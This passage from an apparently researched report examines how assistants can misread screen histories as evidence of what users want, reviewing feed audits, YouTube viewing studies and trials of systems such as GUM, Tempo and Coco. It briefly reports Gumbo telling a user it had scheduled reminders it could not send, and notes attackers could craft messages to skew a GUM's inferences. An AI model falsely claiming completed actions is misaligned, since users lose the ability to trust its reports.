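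If Daniel keeps the price in his head, the log can't show whether he gave up on the form or got the answer he needed. The two cases differ in what he wanted when he opened the form, but both leave the same keystrokes followed by no activity, so each further week of inactivity has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. The log also can't show whether he dropped the trip or booked it by telephone and mentioned it only in person, unless the trip itself leaves some trace.

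He may have abandoned the flight because he preferred the train, in which case his intent changed but his goal of getting to Lisbon did not. The log would show this if he later searched for trains, but not if he bought a ticket at the station.

Asking Daniel would settle most of these cases, but it might not show whether he has given up on something or only postponed it, because he may not have decided. People who keep a page open for "someday" can stay undecided for months, and during that time there is no decision for the log to record.

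## Surveys that ask people whether they wanted what they were shown

Researchers have recorded what appeared on the screens of hundreds of people at a time and then asked them whether they wanted each item. The recordings capture exposure and sometimes engagement, and the answers measure endorsement, so the researchers can check how often exposure, engagement and endorsement agree.

Survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Ruth disagreed with the column about bus lanes but was glad to have read it, so she might answer yes or no to "Did you want to see this?", depending on whether she was thinking of the columnist or of her own reply.

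### Two versions of one Twitter feed

The most detailed study of this kind is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), which covers Twitter (now X), where other people write most of what a user sees. In February 2023, the researchers used a website for paid online tasks to recruit 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants could take part up to four times, and the final data contained 1,730 completed surveys.

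Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their Twitter feed. Twitter ranked this feed using predictions of engagement, such as whether the person would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. They left out adverts.

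Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter.

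Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the full breakdown of answers to that last question in an earlier version of the paper with the same title.

| Wanted tweets like this? | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, ranked | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
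| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Participants gave an answer other than yes for more than a third of the tweets in each feed. The chronological feed drew on accounts they had chosen to follow, so people evidently follow accounts without wanting everything those accounts post.

Twitter's ranking by predicted engagement raised the share of wanted tweets by only about two percentage points over the chronological feed, and it lowered the share for political tweets by four points. The chronological feed had 3.7 wanted political tweets for every unwanted one, compared with 2.5 in the ranked feed. For an assistant inferring what a user wants, a political tweet that Twitter had picked was therefore slightly worse evidence than one that was merely recent.

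Participants detected anger in 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 52% of those in the chronological feed. They detected hostility towards the other side in 44% and 37%, respectively. Across all tweets, the difference in anger was 0.47 standard deviations, measured against how much chronological feeds varied between participants. The differences in partisanship and hostility were about half that size. Participants also reported feeling worse about the other side after reading tweets from the ranked feed, by 0.17 standard deviations.

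Changing the feed could also change what an assistant would infer about someone's politics. Among left-leaning participants, 8% of the political tweets in the chronological feed leaned right, compared with 16% in the ranked feed. An assistant that counted such tweets would see twice as much apparent interest in right-wing politics from the same person. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which he denied.

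The study has some weaknesses as evidence about screen histories. Milli and colleagues did not record what participants clicked on, so they had only Twitter's predictions of engagement. Participants also had to consider tweets they might have scrolled past in ordinary use. Answering so many questions may have tired them, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The sample was younger than Twitter's users overall and more likely to support the Democrats.

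### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a third feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had judged, put the wanted ones first and the unwanted ones last, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's answers therefore reflected some of the same loyalties that critics blame engagement-based ranking for exploiting. An assistant that filtered Ruth's reading this way might remove the column she needs to answer.

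The result may depend on how few tweets there were to choose from. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents, but about half of the tweets came from Twitter's ranking, which may have included few of that kind. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side than the two real feeds did.

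### Likes, reposts and replies

A later study recorded the engagement data that the Twitter audit lacked. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

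The researchers then compared how people ranked the values by importance with the pattern in the posts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their stated values. For the values that X's ranking tended to promote, the correlation was −0.15.

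| What the researchers compared with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly reposted and liked content that matched their stated values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. One explanation is that people often reply to argue. X's published code could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its ranking may have come to favor posts that people argue with.

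The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Only 149 people supplied the engagement data, and about 65 of their 961 likes, reposts and replies (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues also say that the proposed feedback loop needs a causal test. Sharing a post's general values is different from agreeing with it, since two people who both value tradition can disagree about a particular policy.

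An assistant can often tell from the text of a reply whether the person is arguing or agreeing. Likes and reposts contain fewer words, or none, so the assistant has to rely more on what people usually mean by them.

### What reports of regret can measure

*Before You Scroll Again* asked about regret over time spent on social media. Asking about regret lets people say they wish they had chosen differently, even if they wanted what they chose at the time. Someone might want a video when they click on it and wish an hour later that they had done something else.

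For its 2021 report *YouTube Regrets*, the Mozilla Foundation investigated YouTube's recommendations by collecting reports from volunteers. Researchers can use such reports to find kinds of unwanted video they had not thought to look for. But people who volunteer to report bad recommendations are probably more worried about them than most, and may have had worse experiences, so researchers cannot use their reports to estimate how common regret is among YouTube's users.

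Even among the volunteers, a count of regretted videos is hard to interpret without a count of everything they watched. In an invented example, volunteers report 1,000 regretted videos. If they watched 10,000 videos in total, they regretted one in ten, but if they watched a million, they regretted one in a thousand. Comparisons within the reports have the same problem. Recommendations that led to 70% of the regretted videos would look harmful if they led to only 40% of all videos watched, but not if they led to 70% of those too.

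Studies that ask about every item avoid this second problem, but their results still depend on who agrees to take part. In the Twitter audit, people began the study 2,504 times and provided usable answers 1,730 times. Some of the others may have disliked installing software that copied their feeds, and such people could also use Twitter differently.

### Who watches extremist channels on YouTube

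*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), provides some of the best evidence that viewing does reflect attitudes. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,000 Americans about their attitudes rather than about individual videos, and 1,181 of them let a browser extension record their activity for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. The sample included extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed resentful views about race and gender, so the researchers weighted the results to resemble the American adult population.

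The researchers used experts' lists to identify two kinds of channel. "Extremist" channels included those of white supremacists. "Alternative" channels, such as Steven Crowder's, discussed controversial subjects in ways meant to make discredited views seem legitimate. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. But 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time on extremist ones.

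For 851 participants, the researchers also had answers from 2018 to questions about racial resentment and hostile sexism. The hostile sexism questions included whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The researchers' statistical model predicted that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score would watch for 383 minutes. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from 76 to 1,933 minutes, but even the low end is far above 0.4. People gave these answers about two years before the researchers recorded their viewing, so the recorded viewing could not have caused the answers, though earlier viewing could have.

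Among people who watched any alternative videos, those who subscribed to at least one alternative channel averaged 62 minutes a week, while the others averaged 0.2 minutes. Only 3% of all participants reached an alternative channel by following a recommendation from less extreme content without already subscribing to a channel of that kind.

Repeated viewing by a subscriber is probably stronger evidence of what they want than a single view. Someone may open one video because a friend sent it, the title was misleading, or they want to know what others are complaining about. These explanations become less likely when the person subscribes and keeps returning for months. Each return adds to the evidence if it is a fresh decision.

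But the returns are not entirely separate decisions. Subscribing leads YouTube to recommend more of the channel's videos, and people who subscribed to alternative channels received 53% of all recommendations for such videos. Some later views may result partly from the original subscription, just as one advertiser's decision produced ten adverts on Daniel's screen. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also notes that the findings leave open whether recommendations first introduced some viewers to these channels.

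### How many viewers an assistant would misjudge

Suppose an assistant observed 1,000 people who behaved like this sample and wrote "follows alternative political channels" about everyone who had watched an alternative channel. It would write this about 154 people, but only about 60 of them would have watched a video from an alternative channel they subscribed to. The note would probably be wrong about most of the other 94. For extremist channels, it would write a similar note about 61 people, and about 32 of them would have watched a channel they subscribed to.

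A note about attitudes would be riskier still. *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, an earlier report by the same team (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues), found that people with high racial resentment accounted for over 90% of views of alternative and extremist videos. But they were no more likely than participants overall to have watched at least one alternative video (19.4%, compared with 22.1% of all participants). An assistant's designer therefore can't assume that someone who has watched one is probably resentful.

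Both findings can be true because the first counts views and the second counts viewers. A resentful person who watches 200 videos contributes 200 views, while a curious person who watches one contributes a single view. If the two percentages come from comparable groups, having watched one or more alternative videos has a likelihood ratio slightly below 1 for high resentment, so it is no evidence of resentment at all. For extremist channels the figures were 14.7% and 9.2%, which gives a ratio of at least 1.6. That is still weak evidence for such a serious judgement about someone. (The report used older browsing records as well, which may be why more of its participants had watched these channels than in the 2023 paper.)

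An assistant could misjudge subscribers too. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 26% of the time spent on alternative channels, and some of his audience may come for guests who hardly mention politics. The researchers classified whole channels, so their totals include harmless videos. A journalist who covers the far right might subscribe to dozens of these channels and watch them every day. Her screen history would show the repeated, deliberate viewing that usually indicates sympathy, and the assistant would need to know her job to interpret it.

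### Whether to trust what people say or what they do

Surveys can correct inferences from behaviour only if the answers deserve some trust. Researchers distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. Milli and colleagues note that economists have often prioritised revealed preferences, because stated preferences may not predict behaviour and participants may adjust their answers to what they think the researchers want.

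There are serious reasons to treat behaviour as evidence of what people want. Saying yes to a documentary in a survey is much easier than spending an hour watching it. Many people would probably rather say they want documentaries than celebrity gossip, even if they enjoy the gossip every lunchtime and never finish the documentaries. People also forget what they have seen or chosen, as Levy's participants seemed to forget which news outlets they had accepted. And in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which may be a reason to doubt that the ranked feed suited them badly.

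Users may have stayed only because the feed was harder to leave, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The other objections are stronger, although they apply unevenly. Forgetting was hardly a problem in the Twitter audit because the survey displayed each tweet beside the questions. Self-presentation is harder to rule out, because participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted angry political tweets. The ranked feed contained more of these tweets, so some of the "no" answers may have been insincere.

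In the YouTube study, attitudes reported in 2018 were strongly related to viewing in 2020, so the worry that answers fail to predict behaviour looks weaker. The answers were also fairly stable between the two surveys, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. But these questions were about lasting attitudes, and answers about whether someone wants a particular tweet could be much less stable.

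Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If so, the answers contain information about future behaviour that clicks alone had missed, which may persuade even people who trust only behavioural evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check the experts' view because they lack access to the companies' internal results.

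A trial described by Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform, which suggests that most of them did not come for the toxic posts. Enjoyment of the whole platform is an imprecise measure, though, and some participants may have missed particular posts.

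None of this settles what to do when someone sincerely wants a thing now and disowns it later. The later judgement is more reflective, but people can also be too strict with themselves when they are no longer tired or bored. The right judgement to follow probably depends on what the assistant is about to do. What the person wants now is usually a good enough basis for choosing the next song. A preference the assistant will store and act on for months should be one the person would still accept when asked.

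The assistant could record both that the lunchtime gossip reader opens the gossip site most days and that they have said they don't want more of it. Recording only "interested in celebrity news" or only "dislikes celebrity news" would leave out one of these facts. With both recorded, the assistant could leave gossip out of its suggestions and still find yesterday's article when the person asks for it.

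## Field trials of assistants that learn from the screen

Researchers can show people the conclusions that an assistant has drawn from their screens and ask whether they are true, instead of asking about the items on the screens. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials of this kind, using a system called a general user model, or GUM. A GUM keeps a list of propositions about one person, each with a confidence score, and other programs can search the list. One of these programs is Gumbo, an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked. For example, when a wedding invitation appeared on the first author's screen, Gumbo looked for somewhere to rent a suit.

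### Propose, retrieve and revise

A GUM that monitors a screen takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. One model transcribes the screenshots and describes what the user seems to be doing. A filter then removes anything the user would probably not want recorded, such as a bank password. A second model turns the rest into propositions. It reads only text, so it can use the screen's layout only if the transcript describes it.

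In the propose step, this second model explains how the observations relate to the user and then writes a proposition. It scores how much evidence it has from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date. Shaikh and colleagues tell it to score conservatively, because a user "may have only glanced" at an application on the screen.

In the retrieve step, the GUM searches its list for earlier propositions on the same subject, giving less weight to stale ones. In the revise step, the model reads the old and new propositions together with the observations behind them, then rewrites them and scores them again, so confidence can rise or fall. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays on the list but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

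The paper's running example comes from its first author, who likes to browse ice-cream recipes while writing. The GUM had recorded, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically viewed these recipes while writing. It then recorded, with the same confidence, that the user had messaged ice-cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model combined the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and assigned that a confidence of 10.

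If a score of 6 means a probability of 60%, how much a second observation should raise it depends on the starting probability. From 50%, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and two independent ones give about 69%. From 10%, each has a ratio of 13.5, and two give about 95%. Both results fall short of certainty. The new proposition is also stronger than the old ones, since people can send a recipe to a colleague without being regularly distracted by recipes.

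The two observations were at least separate acts, and in the second the user sent something. But the paper describes no check that observations are independent, so a recipe video that started by itself every day might also raise the score. That would be like counting ten showings of one advert as ten pieces of evidence. The instruction to be conservative may not prevent this, since in an appendix the model gives the first ice-cream proposition a 10 straight after reading the warning about glances.

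### Two hundred emails

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the GUM on email, with 18 participants recruited mostly through their university. Each participant exported their latest 200 emails from Gmail's Primary inbox and fed them to a GUM in order. They judged whether each of 30 propositions was accurate. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version that could only propose, and ten from one that could revise but not search its whole list.

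Participants judged 76% of the full system's propositions accurate, compared with 74% and 73% for the simpler versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they compared sets of propositions directly, they preferred the full system's in 62% of its comparisons and the simpler versions' in 42% and 46% of theirs.

A GUM can easily produce propositions that are accurate but uninformative. Shaikh and colleagues note that it could simply output that someone is using their computer. One participant marked as correct a proposition that they were aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money. This sounds much like the warning at the bottom of an investment company's emails. If it came from there, the GUM had attributed the company's words to the participant, and the proposition was still correct because almost everybody knows that investments can lose money.

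The exported emails excluded everything Gmail had filed under Promotions or Social, which contain much of the email that most resembles adverts or feed posts. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a GUM would handle such material. Some marketing probably got through anyway. Another correct proposition described a participant as a likely frequent traveller because they engaged with emails about airline bonuses and credit-card rewards. Frequent travellers do get such emails, but so do many people who once signed up for a card.

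### A scammer's words

One participant received a phishing email, and the GUM inferred that the participant was interested in the email's contents. The participant said this proposition "had a decently high confidence rating, but it wasn't accurate at all".

Fraudsters often send the same message to huge numbers of people without knowing what any of them want, so receiving it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for almost any interest it mentions. The GUM had the full text of the email, but it couldn't infer anything about the reader from that text without first inferring who had written it and why.

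The 76% accuracy figure may not include this mistake, because the researchers asked participants to skip any proposition that violated their privacy. This participant skipped three, and the one about the phishing email may have been among them.

Shaikh and colleagues point out that an attacker could also write messages to change what a GUM infers about someone. They suggest the system might prompt the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. This would catch a message about a lottery win more reliably than a fake invoice sent to someone who routinely pays invoices.

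### Five people's screens

In the second trial, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It watched silently for the first 24 hours, then began making suggestions. The university's ethics board allowed no more than five participants, in case the system did something harmful. All five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances.

Participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Some were plain facts, such as the employer of one participant, known in the paper as P4, who said, "What's so special about this? It's just me." Others were claims about feelings or priorities, including that P4 was unhappy with their job, which P4 also marked as correct. The 79% figure combines both kinds of proposition, even though an employer's name appears all over a work computer and unhappiness has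 to be inferred.

Participants gave a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant, P5, watched people play video games on Twitch, a streaming site. Gumbo inferred which game characters interested P5 from where they paused the stream and which parts they replayed, then found other streamers who played those characters. P5 went on to watch some of these streamers. Few people pause or replay a video they are ignoring, so these actions were much better evidence of P5's interests than the fact that a stream was playing.

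Gumbo was worse at detecting when a task was over, and sometimes suggested things that people were finishing or had already done, like an assistant that offers to complete Daniel's flight booking after he has booked on his phone. It also made suggestions it could not carry out. It told P5 it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it had no way to send any.

### What the confidence scores were worth

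Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score to check whether the system's confidence matched its accuracy. They converted the stated confidence for each proposition to a number between 0 and 1, then compared it with the outcome, which was 1 if the participant judged the proposition accurate and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 when the proposition is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 always produces a score of 0.25.

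The full system scored 0.17 for email and 0.28 for screens. The researchers describe both results as calibrated, but they look less impressive beside simple comparisons. Someone who knew only that 76% of the email propositions were accurate could have given each one a confidence of 0.76, without reading any, and scored 0.18. The same approach would have scored 0.17 in the screen trial. Even a confidence of 0.5 for everything would have done slightly better than the system's 0.28, although the difference is smaller than the 0.04 margin of error.

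Most of the error came from underconfidence, as participants accepted many propositions that the model had given low confidence scores. This is the safer kind of error for an assistant that acts only on high-confidence propositions. In the email trial, participants judged every sampled proposition that the model had scored 10 for confidence to be accurate.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the model was instructed to rate how much evidence there is for a proposition, not how likely it is to be true. An inbox may contain hardly any evidence that its owner knows investments can lose money, so a model that followed its instructions would give that proposition a low score. That low score counts as an error in the Brier score because the proposition is true.

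### From clicks to life goals

Two of the same researchers and four others later tried to infer what people want from life. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system in which a model builds a four-level hierarchy. Operations are single acts, such as a click. Actions are short sequences with one purpose, such as looking up a footballer after a friend mentions him. Activities are recurring groups of actions. At the top are strivings, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that a person keeps returning to. A striving is a kind of goal, usually a very broad one.

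Over several days, the first author watched classical music on YouTube, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news in messages. Tempo grouped these activities as managing homesickness and cultural identity. It then combined them with other evidence to infer a striving to preserve family ties and cultural identity while living abroad. People also order food because they are hungry, and Tempo could not have determined from the order alone which explanation was right.

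Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models cannot always resolve this ambiguity. For example, someone planning to move house may want a stable home for their family or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. Tempo therefore lets people edit every level except the operations, and it keeps their changes when it next revises the hierarchy. It also has them answer twelve questions about their lives before the recording starts.

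The researchers warn Tempo's model that what appears on the screen "may not be what the user is actively doing or what they believe". However, in the shortened instructions printed in the paper, this warning applies only when the model summarises a set of screenshots. Tempo extracts operations from a separate, word-for-word transcript, and in the printed instructions for that step, the researchers instruct the model to identify what the user is doing from text that is merely visible. The model might therefore record something displayed on the screen as something the user did, before it even tries to infer a motive.

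### Accurate goals that may not matter

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people to run Tempo on their laptops for a week and got enough data from 14. They ran three versions of the system on the same recordings: the full version, one without the twelve answers, and one without the answers or the hierarchy, which inferred goals directly from recent observations. Participants rated the results without knowing which version had produced them.

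The table gives average ratings from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), except in the second row.

| What participants rated | Full version | No answers | No answers or hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal is accurate | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Share of goals rated at least 1 for accuracy | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| The goal captures something that matters to me now | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
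| The set reflects what matters to me, not just what I happen to do | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The three versions had similar accuracy ratings, and the simplest had the highest average. But participants were close to neutral on whether its goals, as a set, reflected what mattered to them. One said that many of the goals felt "like things that I just do", such as using a terminal or watching YouTube. A statement that someone watches YouTube can be accurate without describing a goal, so a high accuracy rating does not show that an assistant has learned what a person wants.

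The hierarchy improved the ratings in the last row, but even the better average was less than one point above neutral. Because there were only 14 people and they disagreed a good deal, each average in that row is uncertain by about half a point. When the researchers combined this question with two others about the whole set, the hierarchy's advantage was statistically significant, but the estimate ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

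The third and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. The simplest version's goals seemed to matter nearly as much as the full version's when participants judged them one at a time, but not when they judged them together. The simplest version also produced an average of 6.6 goals per person, compared with 4.9 for the full version, so a few trivial goals may have lowered participants' opinion of the whole set. Or participants may have thought harder about the difference between what they do and what they care about when a question made it explicit.

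The hierarchy may also change what an accuracy rating means. For one participant, the simplest version generated a description of refining the feel of a video game through repeated play-testing, which an observer could check against a recording of his screen. The full version generated the claim that he was developing games independently to establish a professional identity beyond his studies. This could be a real insight into why he makes games, but many ambitious students would be pleased to accept the same description.

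### What people told Tempo beforehand

The twelve answers raised the average rating for whether a goal mattered from 1.16 to 1.46, and the share of goals with a positive rating from 73% to 87%. Sapkota and colleagues emphasise that the questions do not ask people to state their goals, but six ask what matters most to them or worries them most in work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Tempo repeating what people had just told it.

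This is still useful. If Ruth told an assistant that she was responsible for the bus lanes at the transport department, it would be much less likely to conclude from the column that she opposed them. Her answer would change the assistant's starting probabilities, which no amount of detail about the column could do.

But the answers sometimes misled Tempo. One participant pointed out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Another thought the answers had made Tempo read too much into mundane actions. A model primed with a particular goal can interpret almost anything on a screen as progress towards it, and a person who has stated that goal may find the interpretation harder to reject.

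### A Slack message and a conference deadline

Tempo misread the first author's notifications from Slack, a workplace messaging service. The author was only doing administrative work, and the messages were about ethics board paperwork and coordinating a paper. Tempo put them under an activity about taking part in the lab's community, and used that to support a goal of building social capital and professional visibility.

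The hierarchy made this mistake fairly easy to correct. The author selected the activity, saw that the evidence for it was paperwork and removed it. Tempo then reassigned the messages to a research activity. Participants in the trial found goals much harder to correct when they could see only the screenshots behind them. Asked whether they could understand why the system had generated each goal, they gave an average rating of 0.00 with the screenshots and 2.14 with the hierarchy. But one participant who had rejected a goal said they did not know what the right one was and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives.

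Notifications can be useful when a model has context about the user. The GUM paper's first author missed a conference's deadline for cheap registration because the notification was buried among others about an ice-cream recipe, a bill and a job at a start-up. When the researchers asked a language model to pick out the important notifications, it kept them all. When they also gave it propositions from the GUM, including that the author was happy as a PhD student and usually ignored billing notifications, it kept only the conference deadline.

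The notification was good evidence of a deadline but much weaker evidence that the author wanted to go to the conference, since organisers send reminders to many people who don't want to go. The model concluded that the author wanted to go from the propositions. A GUM can in principle record this difference in evidence. In the paper's example of a wedding invitation on the screen, the proposition that the user is invited to a friend's wedding gets a confidence of 1.0, and the proposition that they need to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4.

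The Slack messages were likewise good evidence that somebody needed paperwork from the author that week, but they provided very little evidence about social ambition. An assistant could reasonably have offered to help with the paperwork. A phishing email is reliable evidence only that someone sent it, because the locked account or unpaid bill it describes usually does not exist.

### Learning from accepted and dismissed suggestions

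An assistant can also test its guesses by acting on them and recording what the user does next. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant developed at Nvidia that learns when to offer help. A model on the user's hardware reads recent screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, writes down what the user is doing and probably intends, and decides whether to make a suggestion. Coco builds its longer-term propositions about the user with a method adapted from GUM, and its instructions tell the model not to "treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference".

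Coco learns from the user's reactions. If the user takes up a suggestion, Coco keeps the decision as a good example. If the user rejects it, the model writes a corrected version of its output. Learning only from these reactions could teach Coco to stay silent, because an assistant that never suggests anything is never rejected. The model therefore also looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user later got stuck, kept repeating an operation or turned to an AI tool, and marks these as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible opportunities "rather than confirmed user preferences".

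Ten people used Coco for a week. The version they tried learned by rewriting a list of rules in its instructions. The researchers measured its timing with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A suggestion counted as a hit if the user gave it a thumbs-up, and as a false alarm if the user gave it a thumbs-down or dismissed it without opening it. A miss was a request for help when Coco had offered none. The score is high only if users welcome most suggestions and Coco offers help most of the times they want it.

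The average F1 across participants rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. For a single user, a score of 0.199 means about eight false alarms or misses for every hit, and 0.515 means about two. On the first day, six of the ten participants had a score of zero because Coco had made no helpful suggestions. All six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

Shao and colleagues do not describe a comparison group that used a version of Coco that could not learn, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in how the participants behaved. For instance, each request for help counted as a miss, so the score would rise if people stopped asking. The researchers also point out that people may have wanted help without asking for it. Suggestions that people ignored but did not dismiss apparently did not affect the score.

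The score measures whether the user welcomed the help, which only partly shows whether Coco understood the user's aim. A dismissed suggestion is as ambiguous as the food-delivery notification that Ruth clicked away. She might reject a relevant offer to check the column's figures because she is in the middle of a sentence.

Still, feedback can teach an assistant to distinguish what is on the screen from what the user is doing. The researchers examined the rules that Coco had learned on one author's computer. By the second day, it treated the word "TODO" on the screen as a sign that help might be welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO but stayed silent when they were scrolling through the document, even though the word was on the screen both times.

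Coco can also help create the preferences it learns. It suggested quiz questions to a participant who was studying new material. She liked the idea and used it repeatedly, and Coco became better at timing the offer. Her acceptances were good evidence that by the end of the week she wanted quizzes, but she may not have wanted them at the start.

### When people turned to an AI for help

Before the trial, Shao and colleagues tested Coco on simulated users, using a language model to decide whether a person with a given personality would want help. Learning raised the F1 score from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48, depending on the model. It also increased false alarms, from 5% to 25% for the model later used in the trial. These results show that Coco can learn a simulated user's habits, but real people may behave differently.

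*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between when people turn to AI and when a language model chooses to interact. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and divided it into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI system such as ChatGPT. People tended to use AI in bursts, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. When the researchers gave a language model the same possible moments and let it decide when to interact, its gaps were far more even.

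The researchers measured this with a burstiness score, (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The people scored 0.787 and the language model 0.166, which means the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the average gap for the people and 1.4 times for the model. An assistant trained on simulated users could learn to expect requests at a steady pace, and then misread a real person's busy periods and long silences.

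Tang and colleagues used the recordings to build a test. A system has to predict, from the screenshots up to a given moment, whether the person needs help and what kind. The researchers compare its prediction with the question the person actually asked an AI. This is a stronger check than asking someone whether a flattering sentence sounds right, because people who type a question are usually trying to make themselves understood. However, they may have been asking for someone else, as Ruth would be if she asked about laptops for Tom.

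Tang and colleagues looked at screenshots from the ten minutes before each use of AI and identified those that most resembled the conversation that followed. Many came shortly before the conversation, but others came much earlier, and the researchers conclude that what prompts a request often lies further back than the most recent screen. In their experiments, past context and long-term memory improved predictions, and training on real data worked better than training on synthetic data.

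The test can include only the help that people sought from an AI. If a student got stuck and asked a friend, the recording would contain a need for help that the test would miss. A page's resemblance to the later conversation is also only a rough guide to cause. The page may have prompted the question, or the person may have been reading about the same subject all morning.

### Who gave the ratings

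The trials of Gumbo, Tempo and Coco had 29 participants in total, and their research teams overlapped. Shaikh and Sapkota worked on both GUM and Tempo, and Diyi Yang worked on both GUM and Coco. Thirteen of the 14 people in the Tempo trial were students or postdoctoral researchers. A doctoral student's laptop is full of the student's own papers, code and messages, which make the student's goals fairly easy to infer. Goals might be much harder to infer for someone who mostly shops, watches videos and scrolls through feeds.

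Participants may also have accepted propositions too readily. Sapkota and colleagues raise concerns about the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague descriptions of personality as uniquely one's own. Several of their participants accepted a goal without checking the evidence because it made them feel understood. One way to measure this effect would be to mix in propositions inferred from another participant's screen. If people accepted 60% of the propositions about a stranger, a score of 79% for those about themselves would be much less impressive. Neither the GUM trials nor the Tempo trial included such a comparison.

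Some people changed their behaviour because they knew Tempo was recording. One worked harder than usual, another avoided distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp for the week. Their recordings probably contained less idle browsing than usual, and so fewer of the items an assistant is most likely to misread. A few others became less aware of the recording as the week went on, so their recordings may be closer to normal.

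Better models would fix some of the errors. The GUM sometimes invented applications that were not on the computer or connected unrelated propositions, and newer models may do this less often. A stronger model should also recognise more scams. But it would have no more evidence than the old one about why the Tempo paper's first author had ordered dinner.

Neither Shaikh and colleagues nor Sapkota and colleagues report how often their systems were wrong about material from different sources, such as the user's own writing, other people's messages, adverts and autoplayed videos. An overall figure can hide large differences between sources. Suppose 90% of an assistant's propositions came from the user's own work and 85% of those were accurate, while the other 10% came from adverts and autoplayed videos and only 25% of those were accurate. The overall accuracy would still be 79%, the same as in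 the screen trial.

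## Signals that help tell intent from exposure

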